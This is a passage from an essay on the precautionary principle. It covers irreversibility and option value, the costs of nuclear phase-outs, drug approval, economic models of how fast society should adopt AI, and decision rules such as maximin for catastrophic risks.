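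The two explanations are harder to separate than either side suggests. Ingo Potrykus, one of Golden Rice's inventors, blamed regulation for much of the delay. Regulators approve one particular insertion of the genes, so breeders are encouraged to commit to a line early, and restrictions on field trials make it harder to discover that they have chosen badly. Even so, the 1.4 million years of life are better read as an estimate of what India might have gained from a finished and popular Golden Rice than as the loss caused by regulators.

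In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve commercial growing of Golden Rice. Farmers and campaign groups, including Greenpeace, challenged the approval in court. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit and ordered a halt to commercial growing, citing the lack of scientific agreement on safety. The breeding problems had been solved by then, so a study of the delay in the Philippines after the ruling would not have to guess how much of it was caused by legal action.

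### Reactors that closed after Fukushima

Researchers can measure the effects of withdrawing a technology more easily than the effects of never adopting it. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in March 2011, Japan gradually shut all its reactors and burned imported fuel instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) used regional price differences to estimate how the increases affected deaths in cold weather. People heated their homes less, and the paper attributes at least 1,280 additional deaths to this between 2011 and 2014. The data covered 21 cities with 28% of the population, so the national figure would be higher.

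"Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle" examines Japan's shutdown of its nuclear reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident. It concludes that the shutdown killed more people than the accident, because higher electricity prices led people to use less heating in cold weather. That may be true, but the shutdown couldn't undo the accident. It should be compared with the accidents that the closed reactors might have had if they had stayed open, and nobody could estimate that risk well so soon after a disaster that the operator's safety planning had failed to prevent. Prices also depended on the cost of imported gas and on how the government chose to spread that cost. Subsidising heating for elderly people during cold spells might have prevented many of the deaths, even with every reactor closed.

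Germany shut about half of its nuclear capacity in the same year. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used a statistical model trained on hourly power plant records to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. Their estimate in the version published in 2022 was lower, but deaths from pollution still made up most of it.

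Their $12 billion was well above the largest estimates of what Germany gained from a lower risk of accidents and less nuclear waste. People who fear a very rare and very large accident will distrust those estimates, and no number of years without an accident can settle the matter. Supporters of the phase-out also argue that it helped win political backing for wind and solar power, which the model takes as given. But the deaths from coal count against the phase-out under Steel's test of consistency whether or not that argument is right.

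Caution does not account for every reactor that was never built. Hansen and Tickner point out that by late 1975 American utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 planned units and cancelled nine. Fuel and borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The accident at Three Mile Island, which is often said to have ended reactor construction in the United States, did not happen until 1979. A study that attributed the whole difference between the plans of 1974 and the reactors of 1990 to fear would make the same error as one that blamed regulators for all of Golden Rice's lost years.

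### Whose deaths people notice

Officials see the harm from mistaken permission more easily than the harm from mistaken delay. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept it off the American market because its maker had not tested it adequately, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. She did so under the old law, so the episode shows the value of delay but not of the 1962 amendments that it helped to pass. Even in the United States, companies had given out more than 2.5 million tablets for "experimental" use, and ten women who took them early in pregnancy had babies with deformities that doctors could connect to the drug.

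If a blood-pressure drug on sale in London would have saved someone who died of a stroke in Ohio in 1970, the death certificate would still list only the stroke. The family wouldn't know about the drug, and the doctor probably wouldn't either, since Wardell found that American doctors were mostly unaware of the medicines their British colleagues thought important. Even a researcher who had estimated the number of such deaths couldn't say whether this was one of them.

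Politicians respond to the deaths they can see. The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said that Congress had held too many hearings on approvals to count, but that he could not find one in the agency's history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug. At the 1973 hearings, Senator Nelson challenged Peltzman to "name one, just one significant drug" that Americans lacked, and told him that otherwise he had no case. Peltzman mentioned practolol and oxprenolol, but his main point was about drugs that companies had never developed, which nobody can name. Officials who watch such hearings learn that approving a bad drug can end their careers, and that people rarely notice when they delay a good one.

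This doesn't mean that regulators everywhere lean towards delay, because the victims of a product on sale can also be hard to see. This was true of asbestos for decades, partly because lung cancer caused by asbestos looked like lung cancer caused by smoking. Workers at British plants pointed to the pensioners who came to the annual party as proof that the work was safe, but the former colleagues who would have shown otherwise were ill or dead. Victims are easy to identify when an injury is unusual and soon follows exposure, as with thalidomide, but when it is common and slow to appear, they are as hard to identify as the patient in Ohio.

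Those who lose from a restriction may also have a powerful advocate. A company knows exactly which of its products an agency has delayed, and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader told the Senate that pressure from the drug industry was a thousand times greater than pressure from groups like his. Hansen and Tickner describe incentives for agencies not to act against products already on sale. If an agency admits that a chemical is harmful, the public will expect it to act and may ask why it didn't do so sooner, and the manufacturers may accuse it of hysteria. Officials who approve drugs risk blame for saying yes, so they too can usually avoid trouble by leaving things as they are.

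We therefore can't tell from the historical record which mistake is more common. The European Environment Agency collected hazards that had already harmed people, and critics of regulation collected scares that had already made the news. To compare the rates, someone would have to follow every product that regulators considered in a given year, restricted or not, for as long as asbestos takes to cause cancer. They would also have to estimate what the restricted products would have done. Peltzman could make such an estimate for drugs because he could compare them with earlier drugs and with another country, Britain, and Jarvis and his colleagues had years of records from the same power plants. A technology without precedent has no earlier period or similar product on which to base the estimate, and if every country adopts it at once, there is no country without it to use as a comparison.

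## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Even if nobody knows yet whether a technology will do more harm than good, a regulator may be able to find out later. Waiting makes sense only if she would otherwise lose the chance to act on what she learns. This may be why so many precautionary texts, including the Rio Declaration and the World Charter for Nature, single out irreversible harm.

### What makes a harm irreversible

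A harm is irreversible if people cannot undo it, or can do so only at great cost or after a long time. Nobody can bring back an extinct species. Engineers can strip asbestos out of a school or filter a polluted aquifer, but the work may cost more than anyone will pay. Some technologies become hard to remove because people arrange their lives around them. A city could tear up its motorways, but thousands of people will already have bought houses an hour's drive from work. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) that once secondary schools use language models such as ChatGPT, it may be impossible to roll them back, even if they clearly harm learning.

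A harm can be permanent even if the technology that caused it is easy to withdraw. Thalidomide's victims never recovered, but once the makers stopped selling the tablets, later pregnancies were safe from the drug. A solvent that persisted in groundwater would remain there long after a ban, so waiting for evidence before approval would be worth more for the solvent than for the drug.

Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposed that when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In finance, an option is the right to buy or sell something in the future at a price agreed today, and the investor who pays for it may never use it. Regulators similarly give up a technology's benefits for a while, or spend money on precautions, so that they can still refuse the technology when they know more.

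The regulator has to consider what would be lost by waiting, because calling a harm "irreversible" settles very little. Every death is irreversible, including that of a worker who dies in a fire while she waits for a third rat study. Much spending is irreversible too, since workshops that bought sealed vats cannot get their money back if the solvent proves harmless. A rule against all irreversible harm would therefore forbid almost every choice, which was Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle. In *Irreversibility* (2010), he grants that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time only runs forward. He suggests that people who use the word may mean the loss of flexibility, or the loss of something unique, such as an ancient forest. G. A. Cohen's case for keeping existing valuable things is about uniqueness. Economists have mostly studied flexibility, which they can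 quantify.

### A two-period example

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the value of keeping a choice open. Suppose, for example, that a technology can be used for two periods. It brings a gain of 10 per period if it is safe and a loss of 30 per period if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 20%. Each period of use then brings an average gain of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so the technology is worth having given the present odds.

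| What the regulator does | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts now and cannot undo it | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Waits and learns the truth | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Waits and learns nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Adopts now, sees any harm and can undo it | 2 | 8 | 10 |

If she knows the truth before the second period, she uses the technology only if it is safe, which brings 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. By waiting, she gives up an average gain of 2 in the first period but avoids an average loss of 6 in the second from being stuck with a harmful technology (0.2 × 30). This 6 is the option value, which economists often call quasi-option value, and it equals the difference between waiting with learning and waiting without it. The regulator gets this result by comparing averages, without the special concern for the worst outcome that leads people to maximin.

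The option to wait changes how much risk she should accept. Let p be the chance of harm. If she will learn nothing more, she should adopt whenever p is below 25%, where the expected gains and losses balance. If she can learn by waiting and could not undo adoption, she compares 2 × (10 − 40p) for adopting now with 10 × (1 − p) for waiting. Adopting now is better only if p is below 1/7, about 14%. So a regulator who puts the chance of harm at 20% can consistently believe that the technology is a good bet and that she should hold it back for a period.

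Research is rarely perfect. If a study would catch a harmful technology with probability q, waiting for it is worth 2 + 6q, which is more than 4 only if q is above one third. Withdrawing a harmful technology usually has a cost too. If that cost is c, adopting now is worth 10 − 0.2c, which is more than the 8 from waiting as long as c is below 10, the benefits of a whole period.

Waiting may itself cause a permanent loss. In an epidemic, an extra six months of vaccine trials can lead to deaths that an effective vaccine would have prevented. If the loss is L, waiting is worth 8 − L. Once L is above 4, the regulator should adopt now, even though she cannot undo adoption and would have learned the truth by waiting. Precautions can also be hard to reverse. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, cite the economist Charles Kolstad's observation that a country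 that invests in pollution control cannot instantly get rid of the equipment if it later learns that the damage is low.

Delay is therefore worthwhile when it produces information, adoption is hard to undo and little is lost by waiting. A regulator who delays a decision without commissioning research gets 2, the worst result in the table.

### When expected learning favours less restraint

The example allowed only two choices, adopting the technology or not. With most pollutants, people can choose how much to use, and Gollier and colleagues examined whether the precautionary principle makes economic sense in that case. In their model, people consume a good in two periods, and part of what they consume in the first remains toxic in the second. Nobody knows how toxic it is, but researchers will report their findings between the periods. Gollier and colleagues compare two societies that face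 the same risk, one of which expects better research. They take the principle to mean that the society expecting better research should consume no more in the first period than the other.

Expecting better research has two opposite effects on how much people consume now of a good that may be harmful. They will be able to consume freely later if the good proves harmless and cut back if it does not. On average this makes them better off later, so they have less need to hold back now. But their later consumption also becomes harder to predict, because it depends heavily on what the research finds. Economists call people prudent if they save more when their future becomes riskier, and prudent people will respond to this uncertainty by consuming less of the good now.

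People's preferences determine which effect is larger. If v is the utility that people get from consumption, absolute risk aversion is A = −v″/v′ and absolute prudence is P = −v‴/v″. Better research reduces first-period consumption if P is larger than 2A and increases it if P is smaller. This holds for any risk within a family of utility functions that includes most of the standard ones. Outside that family, it holds only if the risk is small or has two possible outcomes.

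Economists often assume that people have constant relative risk aversion, written γ. Then A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, where c is consumption, so the condition becomes γ < 1. Someone with γ = 1 gets the same extra utility from doubling their consumption whether they are rich or poor, and the prospect of better science makes no difference to how much they should consume now. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and note that it would have to be about 30 to explain why shares have paid so much more than safe investments. If the estimates above 1 are right, the prospect of better science is a reason to use more of a suspect substance today.

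People who dislike risk more respond with less restraint because an extra unit of consumption loses value faster for them as they become better off. Research will make them better off later, so they gain little by saving now.

Irreversibility adds a reason for caution. Gollier and colleagues introduce it by assuming that nobody can remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. In their example with γ = 0.5, improving the research cuts first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without this constraint, and from 10 to less than 2 with it. With γ = 2, better research and irreversibility have opposing effects, and as research improves, consumption falls slightly over one range and rises over another.

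A society with a high γ might still restrict the substance severely on the evidence it already has. The result only concerns whether the prospect of better evidence should make it restrict the substance more or less. But it qualifies the usual economic defence of precaution, since expecting to know more soon is sometimes a valid reason to restrict the substance a little less now.

### Collingridge's dilemma

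Option value depends on regulators still being able to act when the information arrives. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why they often can't. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, so many people and businesses depend on it that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

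In the two-period example, this means the cost of withdrawal, c, rises while people are learning. A regulator may approve a technology because she could withdraw it cheaply, then find that she no longer can when the bad news comes. She would have expected a total of 10 but may end up with little more than 4.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, describes a similar problem with AI. By the time its harms emerge, developers may have developed one design so far that switching to a less harmful one is difficult or impossible. He cites research on nuclear power, where military needs influenced the choice of reactor more than safety or efficiency, and later builders were largely limited to that choice. Gans suggests that governments pay for work on rival designs even while one design dominates the market. Collingridge also favored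 technologies that are easy to correct over attempts to improve prediction. Such measures can make delay less necessary because they limit the damage from a wrong choice.

The dilemma is much more severe in some cases than in others. Governments phased out ozone-destroying gases even after whole industries had come to depend on them, largely because manufacturers could supply substitutes. But substitutes are not always enough. Britain was slow to ban asbestos even when they existed.

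### If people learn by waiting

With AI in mind, economists have recently modeled how fast society should adopt a technology while still learning about its dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman divide an economy into many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. They assume that a disaster, if there is one, comes to light at a constant rate λ, however many sectors use the technology. As long as none has come to light, the odds of a disaster shrink in proportion to e^(−λt), where t is the time elapsed.

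The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows. In the illustration, the chance of disaster starts at 20%, which is double the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts because it also covers lesser harms. A disaster takes 20 years on average to show itself, so λ is 0.05 a year. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. The damage would be one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

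So society should adopt the better technology more slowly. This follows partly from the assumption that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so delaying a few years now loses relatively little of it. The result holds when the possible damage is large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the value of what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

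The figures of 40 and 60 years are not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman say the numbers behind them are hugely uncertain. The figures depend heavily on the assumption that a disaster takes 20 years to appear. If it took two years, each year without a disaster would provide ten times as much reassurance, measured in log odds. They also assume that learning does not depend on use, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for some dangers, such as a language model's ability to help with cyberattacks, which researchers can test before release. In their conclusion, though, Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption may also help people learn.

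### If people learn only by use

Gans argues that the case for delay depends heavily on this assumption, which he calls "lab learning". In his own model, people can discover a harm only if somebody uses AI, and the chance of discovering it in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. If nobody adopts AI, nobody knows more about its harms in the second period than in the first.

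In the two-period example, then, a regulator who waits learns nothing and gets 2. Adopting now is worth 4 if she cannot undo it and 10 if she can, so she should adopt now in either case. She was right to wait when she would have learned the truth just by waiting, even though the technology and odds were the same.

She can do a little better by adopting only in part. If a share x of the economy adopts irreversibly in the first period, and the chance of discovering a harm is also x, the total is 2 + 8x − 6x². The total peaks at about 4.7, when two thirds of the economy adopts. The remaining third can still stay out if a harm is discovered.

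A reversible technology can be worth trying even if using it is expected to produce a loss at first. Suppose the chance of harm is 30%, so that each period of use loses 2 on average. One period of full use shows whether the technology is safe, and the regulator continues only if it is, which adds an average of 0.7 × 10 = 7. The expected total is 5, compared with zero if she never adopts it. Trying the technology is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is below 40%. The limit was 25% without learning, and about 14% for an irreversible technology that she could study by waiting.

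Gans compares how much society should adopt in the first period with how much it should adopt if it could never learn anything:

| | Society can undo adoption | Society cannot undo adoption |
|---|---|---|
| It learns by use | More | Less if adoption looks worthwhile on present odds, sometimes more if it doesn't |
| It learns in the laboratory | The same | Less if adoption looks worthwhile on present odds, the same if it doesn't |

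Most real technologies fall somewhere between the two rows. Gans thinks laboratory testing works well for drugs and building materials, because they behave in use much as they did in the test. He is more doubtful when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For example, generative AI may discourage students at first by making their work harder to assess, and later help them by providing personal tuition. A short trial would show only the discouragement, so regulators might hold back a useful technology.

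But using a technology can also be a poor way to learn about its harms. Gans assumes that full adoption reveals any harm within one period and that regulators then act on it. With asbestos, both steps took decades. The knowledge gained from harm to the first people affected also mostly benefits others. Those first people may not have agreed to this, as with the households near the workshops, and a calculation of average gains doesn't include their consent.

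### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that can scale a technology up but never down, with information arriving both as the scale increases and as time passes. Some harms may come to light only after widespread use over a long time. A large trial over one year and a small trial over twenty could both miss a rare cancer that takes twenty years to develop.

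The regulator also faces a firm that knows at least as much as she does and has different interests. The firm may gain more than society if the technology succeeds, or suffer less if it fails. She doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly how far its interests differ from society's, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that does best in the worst case, across every way the firm might learn and every such difference in interests.

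One proposal is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast she would scale up the technology if she controlled it herself and had only her own information. She sets that path as a cap and revises it as she learns more. The firm may move at any speed up to the cap without paying a tax or fee.

The proof relies on the firm being keener on the technology than society is. If the firm stays below the cap, it must have seen bad news, or think bad news is likely enough to be worth waiting for, and society would then want it to slow down too. The firm's use of its private knowledge can therefore only improve on what the regulator would have achieved alone.

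They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, no other policy offers the same guarantee without later giving the regulator a reason to abandon it. This matters because a firm that expects a rule to change will try to influence the change. It might hold back in the hope of a better deal, or rush ahead before a stricter rule arrives.

The theorem gives the form of the policy but not the speed. To calculate the cap, the regulator still needs a probability of harm, which the two toxicologists in the solvent case could not agree on. She must also be able to measure the technology's scale and enforce a hard limit on it. The model has only one firm, which is never more cautious than society. But a company that fears lawsuits more than the public fears the harm might go too slowly, and a cap would not speed it up.

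Waiting may also give people time to make a technology safer, as well as to learn how dangerous it is. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a speed limit is still the best policy in that case. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown.

### Limited trials

If regulators can learn whether a technology is harmful only from its use, and full adoption is hard to undo, a limited trial is the obvious compromise. Suppose a tenth of the economy in the two-period example adopts the technology irreversibly, and this is certain to reveal any harm. The trial yields 0.2 in the first period. In the second, everyone adopts the technology if it is safe, and only the original tenth suffers if it is not, so that period is worth 8 − 0.6 = 7.4 on average. The total of 7.6 is almost as good as learning the truth by waiting.

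But if the trial has only a 10% chance of revealing a harm, it is worth about 2.7, and adopting everywhere at once would be better. In this example, a trial of any size is better than full adoption only if it would reveal a harmful technology more than a third of the time. Regulators should therefore ask first what a trial would detect. They may learn more from a carefully monitored trial in ten workshops than from a trial in a thousand workshops that nobody inspects.

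Acemoglu and Lensman propose a version they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors where the technology could do little damage may use it freely, and the rest must wait until a set date. They show that, when firms bear only part of the damage they cause, some sandbox is always better than no regulation. A uniform tax would slow adoption in every sector but could not change the order in which sectors adopt. This is a drawback when the most dangerous uses are also the most profitable, as disinformation might be for a social media company. But regulators need to know roughly where the dangers lie to draw the line between sectors, and this is often what they hoped to learn.

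Trials also need a firm size limit. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend combining a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experiments. They show that without a quota, outcomes can be arbitrarily bad, because a firm may learn just enough to stay mildly optimistic and keep experimenting.

Even a well-run trial will miss some harms. If a product injures one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people has less than a 10% chance of producing a single case. Some diseases, such as those caused by asbestos, take longer to appear than any trial is likely to last. Other effects depend on scale. For example, one field of a weedkiller-tolerant crop will not show whether weeds across a region would become resistant. From a two-year trial of the solvent in ten workshops with monitored wells, the regulator would learn a good deal about fires and leaks but almost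 nothing about cancer. She would still want the third rat study, and could run it at the same time.

The trial must also stay contained. A regulator can close ten workshops but can't recall pollen that has reached neighbouring fields or software that thousands of people have copied. If the first serious failure could be a catastrophe, a trial might cause the harm it was meant to reveal, and the knowledge would come too late to be useful.

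## Catastrophic harm and rules for the worst case

A regulator who can't run a safe trial and won't learn anything by waiting has to decide on the evidence she already has. For most products she can compare expected gains and losses, as with the solvent. A huge loss already weighs heavily in that comparison even if it is unlikely, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million lives counts as much as the certain loss of a thousand. So anyone who wants a special rule for catastrophes has to explain what is wrong with this calculation.

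### What counts as a catastrophe

Whether societies can recover from a harm matters as well as its size. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, but the societies it struck recovered. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because the surviving 1% might rebuild, but there would be no future generations after the second war.

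A catastrophe is a harm to a large part of society from which the survivors would recover only after many generations, if at all. The extinction of one beetle species is irreversible but usually too small a harm to qualify. The solvent does not qualify either, even if it causes cancer and pollutes every well near a workshop.

The ability to recover matters because ordinary weighing relies on gains from some decisions to make up for losses from others. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, compares a coin toss that pays $10 for heads and nothing for tails with a sure $4. Reasonable people can disagree about which to take on a single toss. But over a thousand tosses the gamble will almost certainly pay about $5,000, against $4,000 for the safe choice, so even cautious people should take it. An agency that approves hundreds of minor products can similarly expect its gains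 to offset its losses, but a society that one bad decision could destroy may have no later decisions to make up the loss.

### Three rules and three answers

Suppose a company has engineered a soil bacterium that supplies crops with nitrogen, so that farmers need much less fertiliser. The bacterium spreads by itself, and nobody could remove it once it was released. Greenhouse experiments suggest that it might crowd out other microbes that crops need, in which case harvests would fail across whole continents. The company also has a weakened strain that does less good and dies after one season. The regulator can allow either strain or neither.

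| Option | Bacterium is harmless | Bacterium is harmful | Average if the chance of harm is 1% | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the full strain | 100 | −5,000 | 49 | −5,000 | 5,000 |
| Release the crippled strain | 40 | −20 | 39.4 | −20 | 60 |
| Release nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If she goes by expected value, she releases the full strain when she puts the chance of harm at 1%, but chooses the crippled one at 2%. The two options have equal expected value at about 1.2%, and nobody could estimate the chance that precisely for an organism that has never been outside a greenhouse.

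Under maximin, she compares only the worst outcome of each option and picks the least bad, so she needs no probabilities. She releases nothing, which avoids the −5,000 but also gives up a likely gain of 40 to avoid a possible loss of 20. That trade is hard to defend unless she thinks harm is very likely.

The last column shows minimax regret. Regret is the difference between what she gets and the best she could have got if she had known the truth. For example, if the bacterium is harmless and she released nothing, her regret is 100. Under this rule she chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is to release the crippled strain. The rule accounts for benefits she might forgo, but to use it she must put a number on how much better one outcome is than another, whereas for maximin she only has to rank them.

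It isn't always obvious which of these two rules is the cautious one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Sven Ove Hansson (1997) in which a lake is dying and scientists disagree about why. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, and would certainly harm animals that drink there. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. The worst outcome is −17 with treatment, if the lake dies anyway, and −12 without it, so maximin favours doing nothing. But the largest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it, so minimax regret favours treatment. Hansson thought that precaution meant avoiding the worst case and sided with maximin, though someone who cares about the lake might well think that treating it is the precaution.

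### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

The economist John Harsanyi (1975) gave the best-known argument against maximin, in a critique of the philosopher John Rawls, who had used it to defend his principles of justice. Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and a much better one in Chicago that he would have to fly to. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires him to stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash and however good the Chicago job. It would also forbid him to cross a street, since a car might hit him.

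The example shows that a remote possibility can determine the decision under maximin. The decision would be the same if the chance of disaster rose from one in a million to one in two. The regulator's decision about the bacterium would also stay the same if the full strain's benefits were a hundred times larger. Rawls replied that he had never proposed maximin for everyday choices and thought it reasonable only under special conditions. Harsanyi found it odd that a principle could be right for large decisions and absurd for small ones. But the Chicago traveller knows roughly how rarely planes crash, and he cares a great deal about the better job. Maximin might still make sense for someone who didn't know the odds and didn't care much about the possible gain.

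### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned this reply into a version of the precautionary principle in 2006. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, he would use maximin only if four conditions hold:

1. The regulator has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. She cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin would secure.
3. The options she would reject under maximin could have unacceptable outcomes.
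4. All the outcomes she considers are realistic.

Under these conditions, she can't use maximin to reject the crippled strain in favour of releasing nothing, because its worst outcome is one poor season, which farmers can survive. Ordinary weighing favours releasing it unless the chance of harm is above two thirds. The full strain could have an unacceptable outcome, and nobody has a reliable probability for it. So the choice between the two strains depends mainly on whether she meets the second condition by caring little about the extra 60, and on whether the greenhouse experiments suggest that the danger is realistic. She may be able to do without the 60 if it is money saved on fertiliser. But if it means that millions of children will be properly fed, she can't say that she cares little about it, and Gardiner's argument for maximin no longer applies.

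When the second and third conditions clearly hold, maximin is useful even though most sensible rules would lead to the same decision, because the regulator can apply it without first settling whether the chance of harm is 1% or 10%. If the full strain offered an extra gain of 1 and a possible loss of 5,000, she would refuse it on expected value too, provided the chance of harm was above about 0.02%. Gardiner's conditions rule out the absurd uses of maximin partly by limiting it to choices like this one, where the rules agree.

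Gardiner thought his version fitted the cases where people already agree that precaution is right, such as buying insurance. He also applied it to climate change, where he thought people mostly disagreed about whether the conditions were met, for example about which outcomes were unacceptable. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply, denies that any single principle fits these cases best. It offers a few practices from navigation instead, and argues that nobody can rank such practices as stronger or weaker. This is a good reason not to treat the four conditions as a complete theory of caution, but they can still serve as a test for one kind of exception.

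### What Sunstein allows for catastrophes

Sunstein rejected the strong precautionary principle because he thought it forbade every option, but in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* he proposed special precautions against catastrophic worst cases, for three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a rare disaster. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only after they have left office. And regulators sometimes face true uncertainty, with no probabilities to work from. The first two reasons are compatible with ordinary weighing of risks and benefits, since they concern people who do it badly or fail to do it.

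He was more sceptical in "Maximin" (2020), where he described the rule as a terrible idea for regulation in general but thought it could be attractive in four situations. In one, the worst case is fairly likely. In another, it is so bad that preventing it is worth the cost even at a low probability. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis may give the same answer in both. Tomasik similarly argues in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* that expected value alone can justify great caution about novel and transformative technologies.

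Only the other two situations might require a different method: probability distributions in which extreme outcomes are unusually likely, and uncertainty so deep that nobody can give probabilities. Even then, Sunstein worried about precautions that are very expensive or that block very large gains. A technology may have a small or unknown chance of producing what he called a miracle, such as a cure for a major disease. A regulator who counts unlikely disasters but ignores unlikely miracles needs a reason for treating them differently. Parfit's comparison may supply one, since a society can usually try again after missing a miracle but not after a catastrophe.

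### Ruin by repetition

Nassim Taleb, a writer on probability and former trader, and four co-authors (2014) argued against ever using cost-benefit analysis for risks of "ruin", their word for losses so complete that nobody can recover from them. If each exposure to a risk has an independent probability p of causing ruin, the chance of surviving n exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1%, each exposure looks safe on its own, but a society has about a 90% chance of surviving 100 exposures, about 37% for 1,000, and less than 1% for 5,000.

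This can be hard to see from an average. Suppose a gambler repeatedly bets everything she owns, with a 60% chance of tripling it and a 40% chance of losing it all. After ten rounds, her average wealth is about 357 times what she started with. But there is a 99.4% chance that she has nothing, and the average is high only because she would have 59,049 times her starting wealth if she won every round.

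This is a good argument against adding up money without considering what it is for. It is weaker against expected value as decision theorists use the idea, because a gambler who hates being penniless can give that outcome a very low value and so refuse the bet.

The survival figures also depend on the risk being repeated. A society that takes a 0.1% risk only once has a 99.9% chance of survival. Taleb and his co-authors can answer that people who accept one such risk will accept the next for the same reason, and that anything released permanently creates a new exposure every year. But the risk may fall as people learn. If it starts at 0.1% and halves with each exposure, the total risk never exceeds about 0.2%.

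The assumption that the risks are independent matters even more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, with a 1% risk of ruin per use, and a 90% chance that it is entirely safe. The average risk on the first use is again 0.1%, but the chance of surviving 1,000 uses is about 90%, because most of the uncertainty is about whether the technology is dangerous at all. Safe use is also evidence of safety. If 300 uses pass without ruin, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls from 10% to about 0.5%. In other cases, the 37% chance of survival is too optimistic, because the danger per use grows as a technology spreads or becomes more powerful.

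Every society also faces some background risk of ruin, such as from asteroids. Over a long enough time, even a small constant risk makes ruin almost certain, whether or not anyone adopts a new technology. A rule that forbids any chance of ruin is therefore impossible to follow. A regulator can instead set a limit on the total risk and ask how much each technology would raise or lower it.

Taleb and his co-authors applied their argument only to harms that could spread worldwide. They thought the harm from nuclear power was comparatively limited and well understood, but wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops. LSE's *Risky Business* lists among their reasons the possible collapse of vast fields of identical plants and the difficulty of testing for ecological harm without releasing the crops. Conventional varieties also cover huge areas, so the danger from uniform fields isn't specific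 to genetic modification. The 37% calculation doesn't help settle the matter, because it starts from a risk of 0.1% and nobody has shown that a modified crop carries any such risk of global ruin.

### Weitzman's extreme tails

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) found a problem in cost-benefit analysis while writing about climate change. Researchers have few observations of climate extremes, so they don't know how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Accounting for that ignorance produces a fat-tailed distribution, in which very bad outcomes are much more likely than they would be on a bell curve.

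Suppose future income might be halved once, twice, three times and so on. In the standard model with relative risk aversion γ of 2, each halving makes an extra pound worth four times as much. If each further halving is a tenth as likely as the one before, the extreme cases add less and less to the total, and an analyst can safely ignore them. But if the probability of k halvings falls only in proportion to 1/k³, each case contributes in proportion to 4ᵏ/k³. The fourth case then matters as much as the first, and the tenth about 260 times as much. The sum grows without limit, which implies that a society should be willing to give up almost everything it has today to pass a little more to the future. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

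William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the infinity came from the model's assumptions. The model makes an extra pound infinitely valuable as income approaches zero, so people would pay any price to remove the tiniest chance of losing everything. People don't spend that way to prevent asteroid strikes, and a society that tried would have no money left to prevent the many other conceivable disasters. Nordhaus also argued that governments can tighten their policies as evidence of danger emerges, so a climate catastrophe would require both extreme bad luck and a failure to respond.

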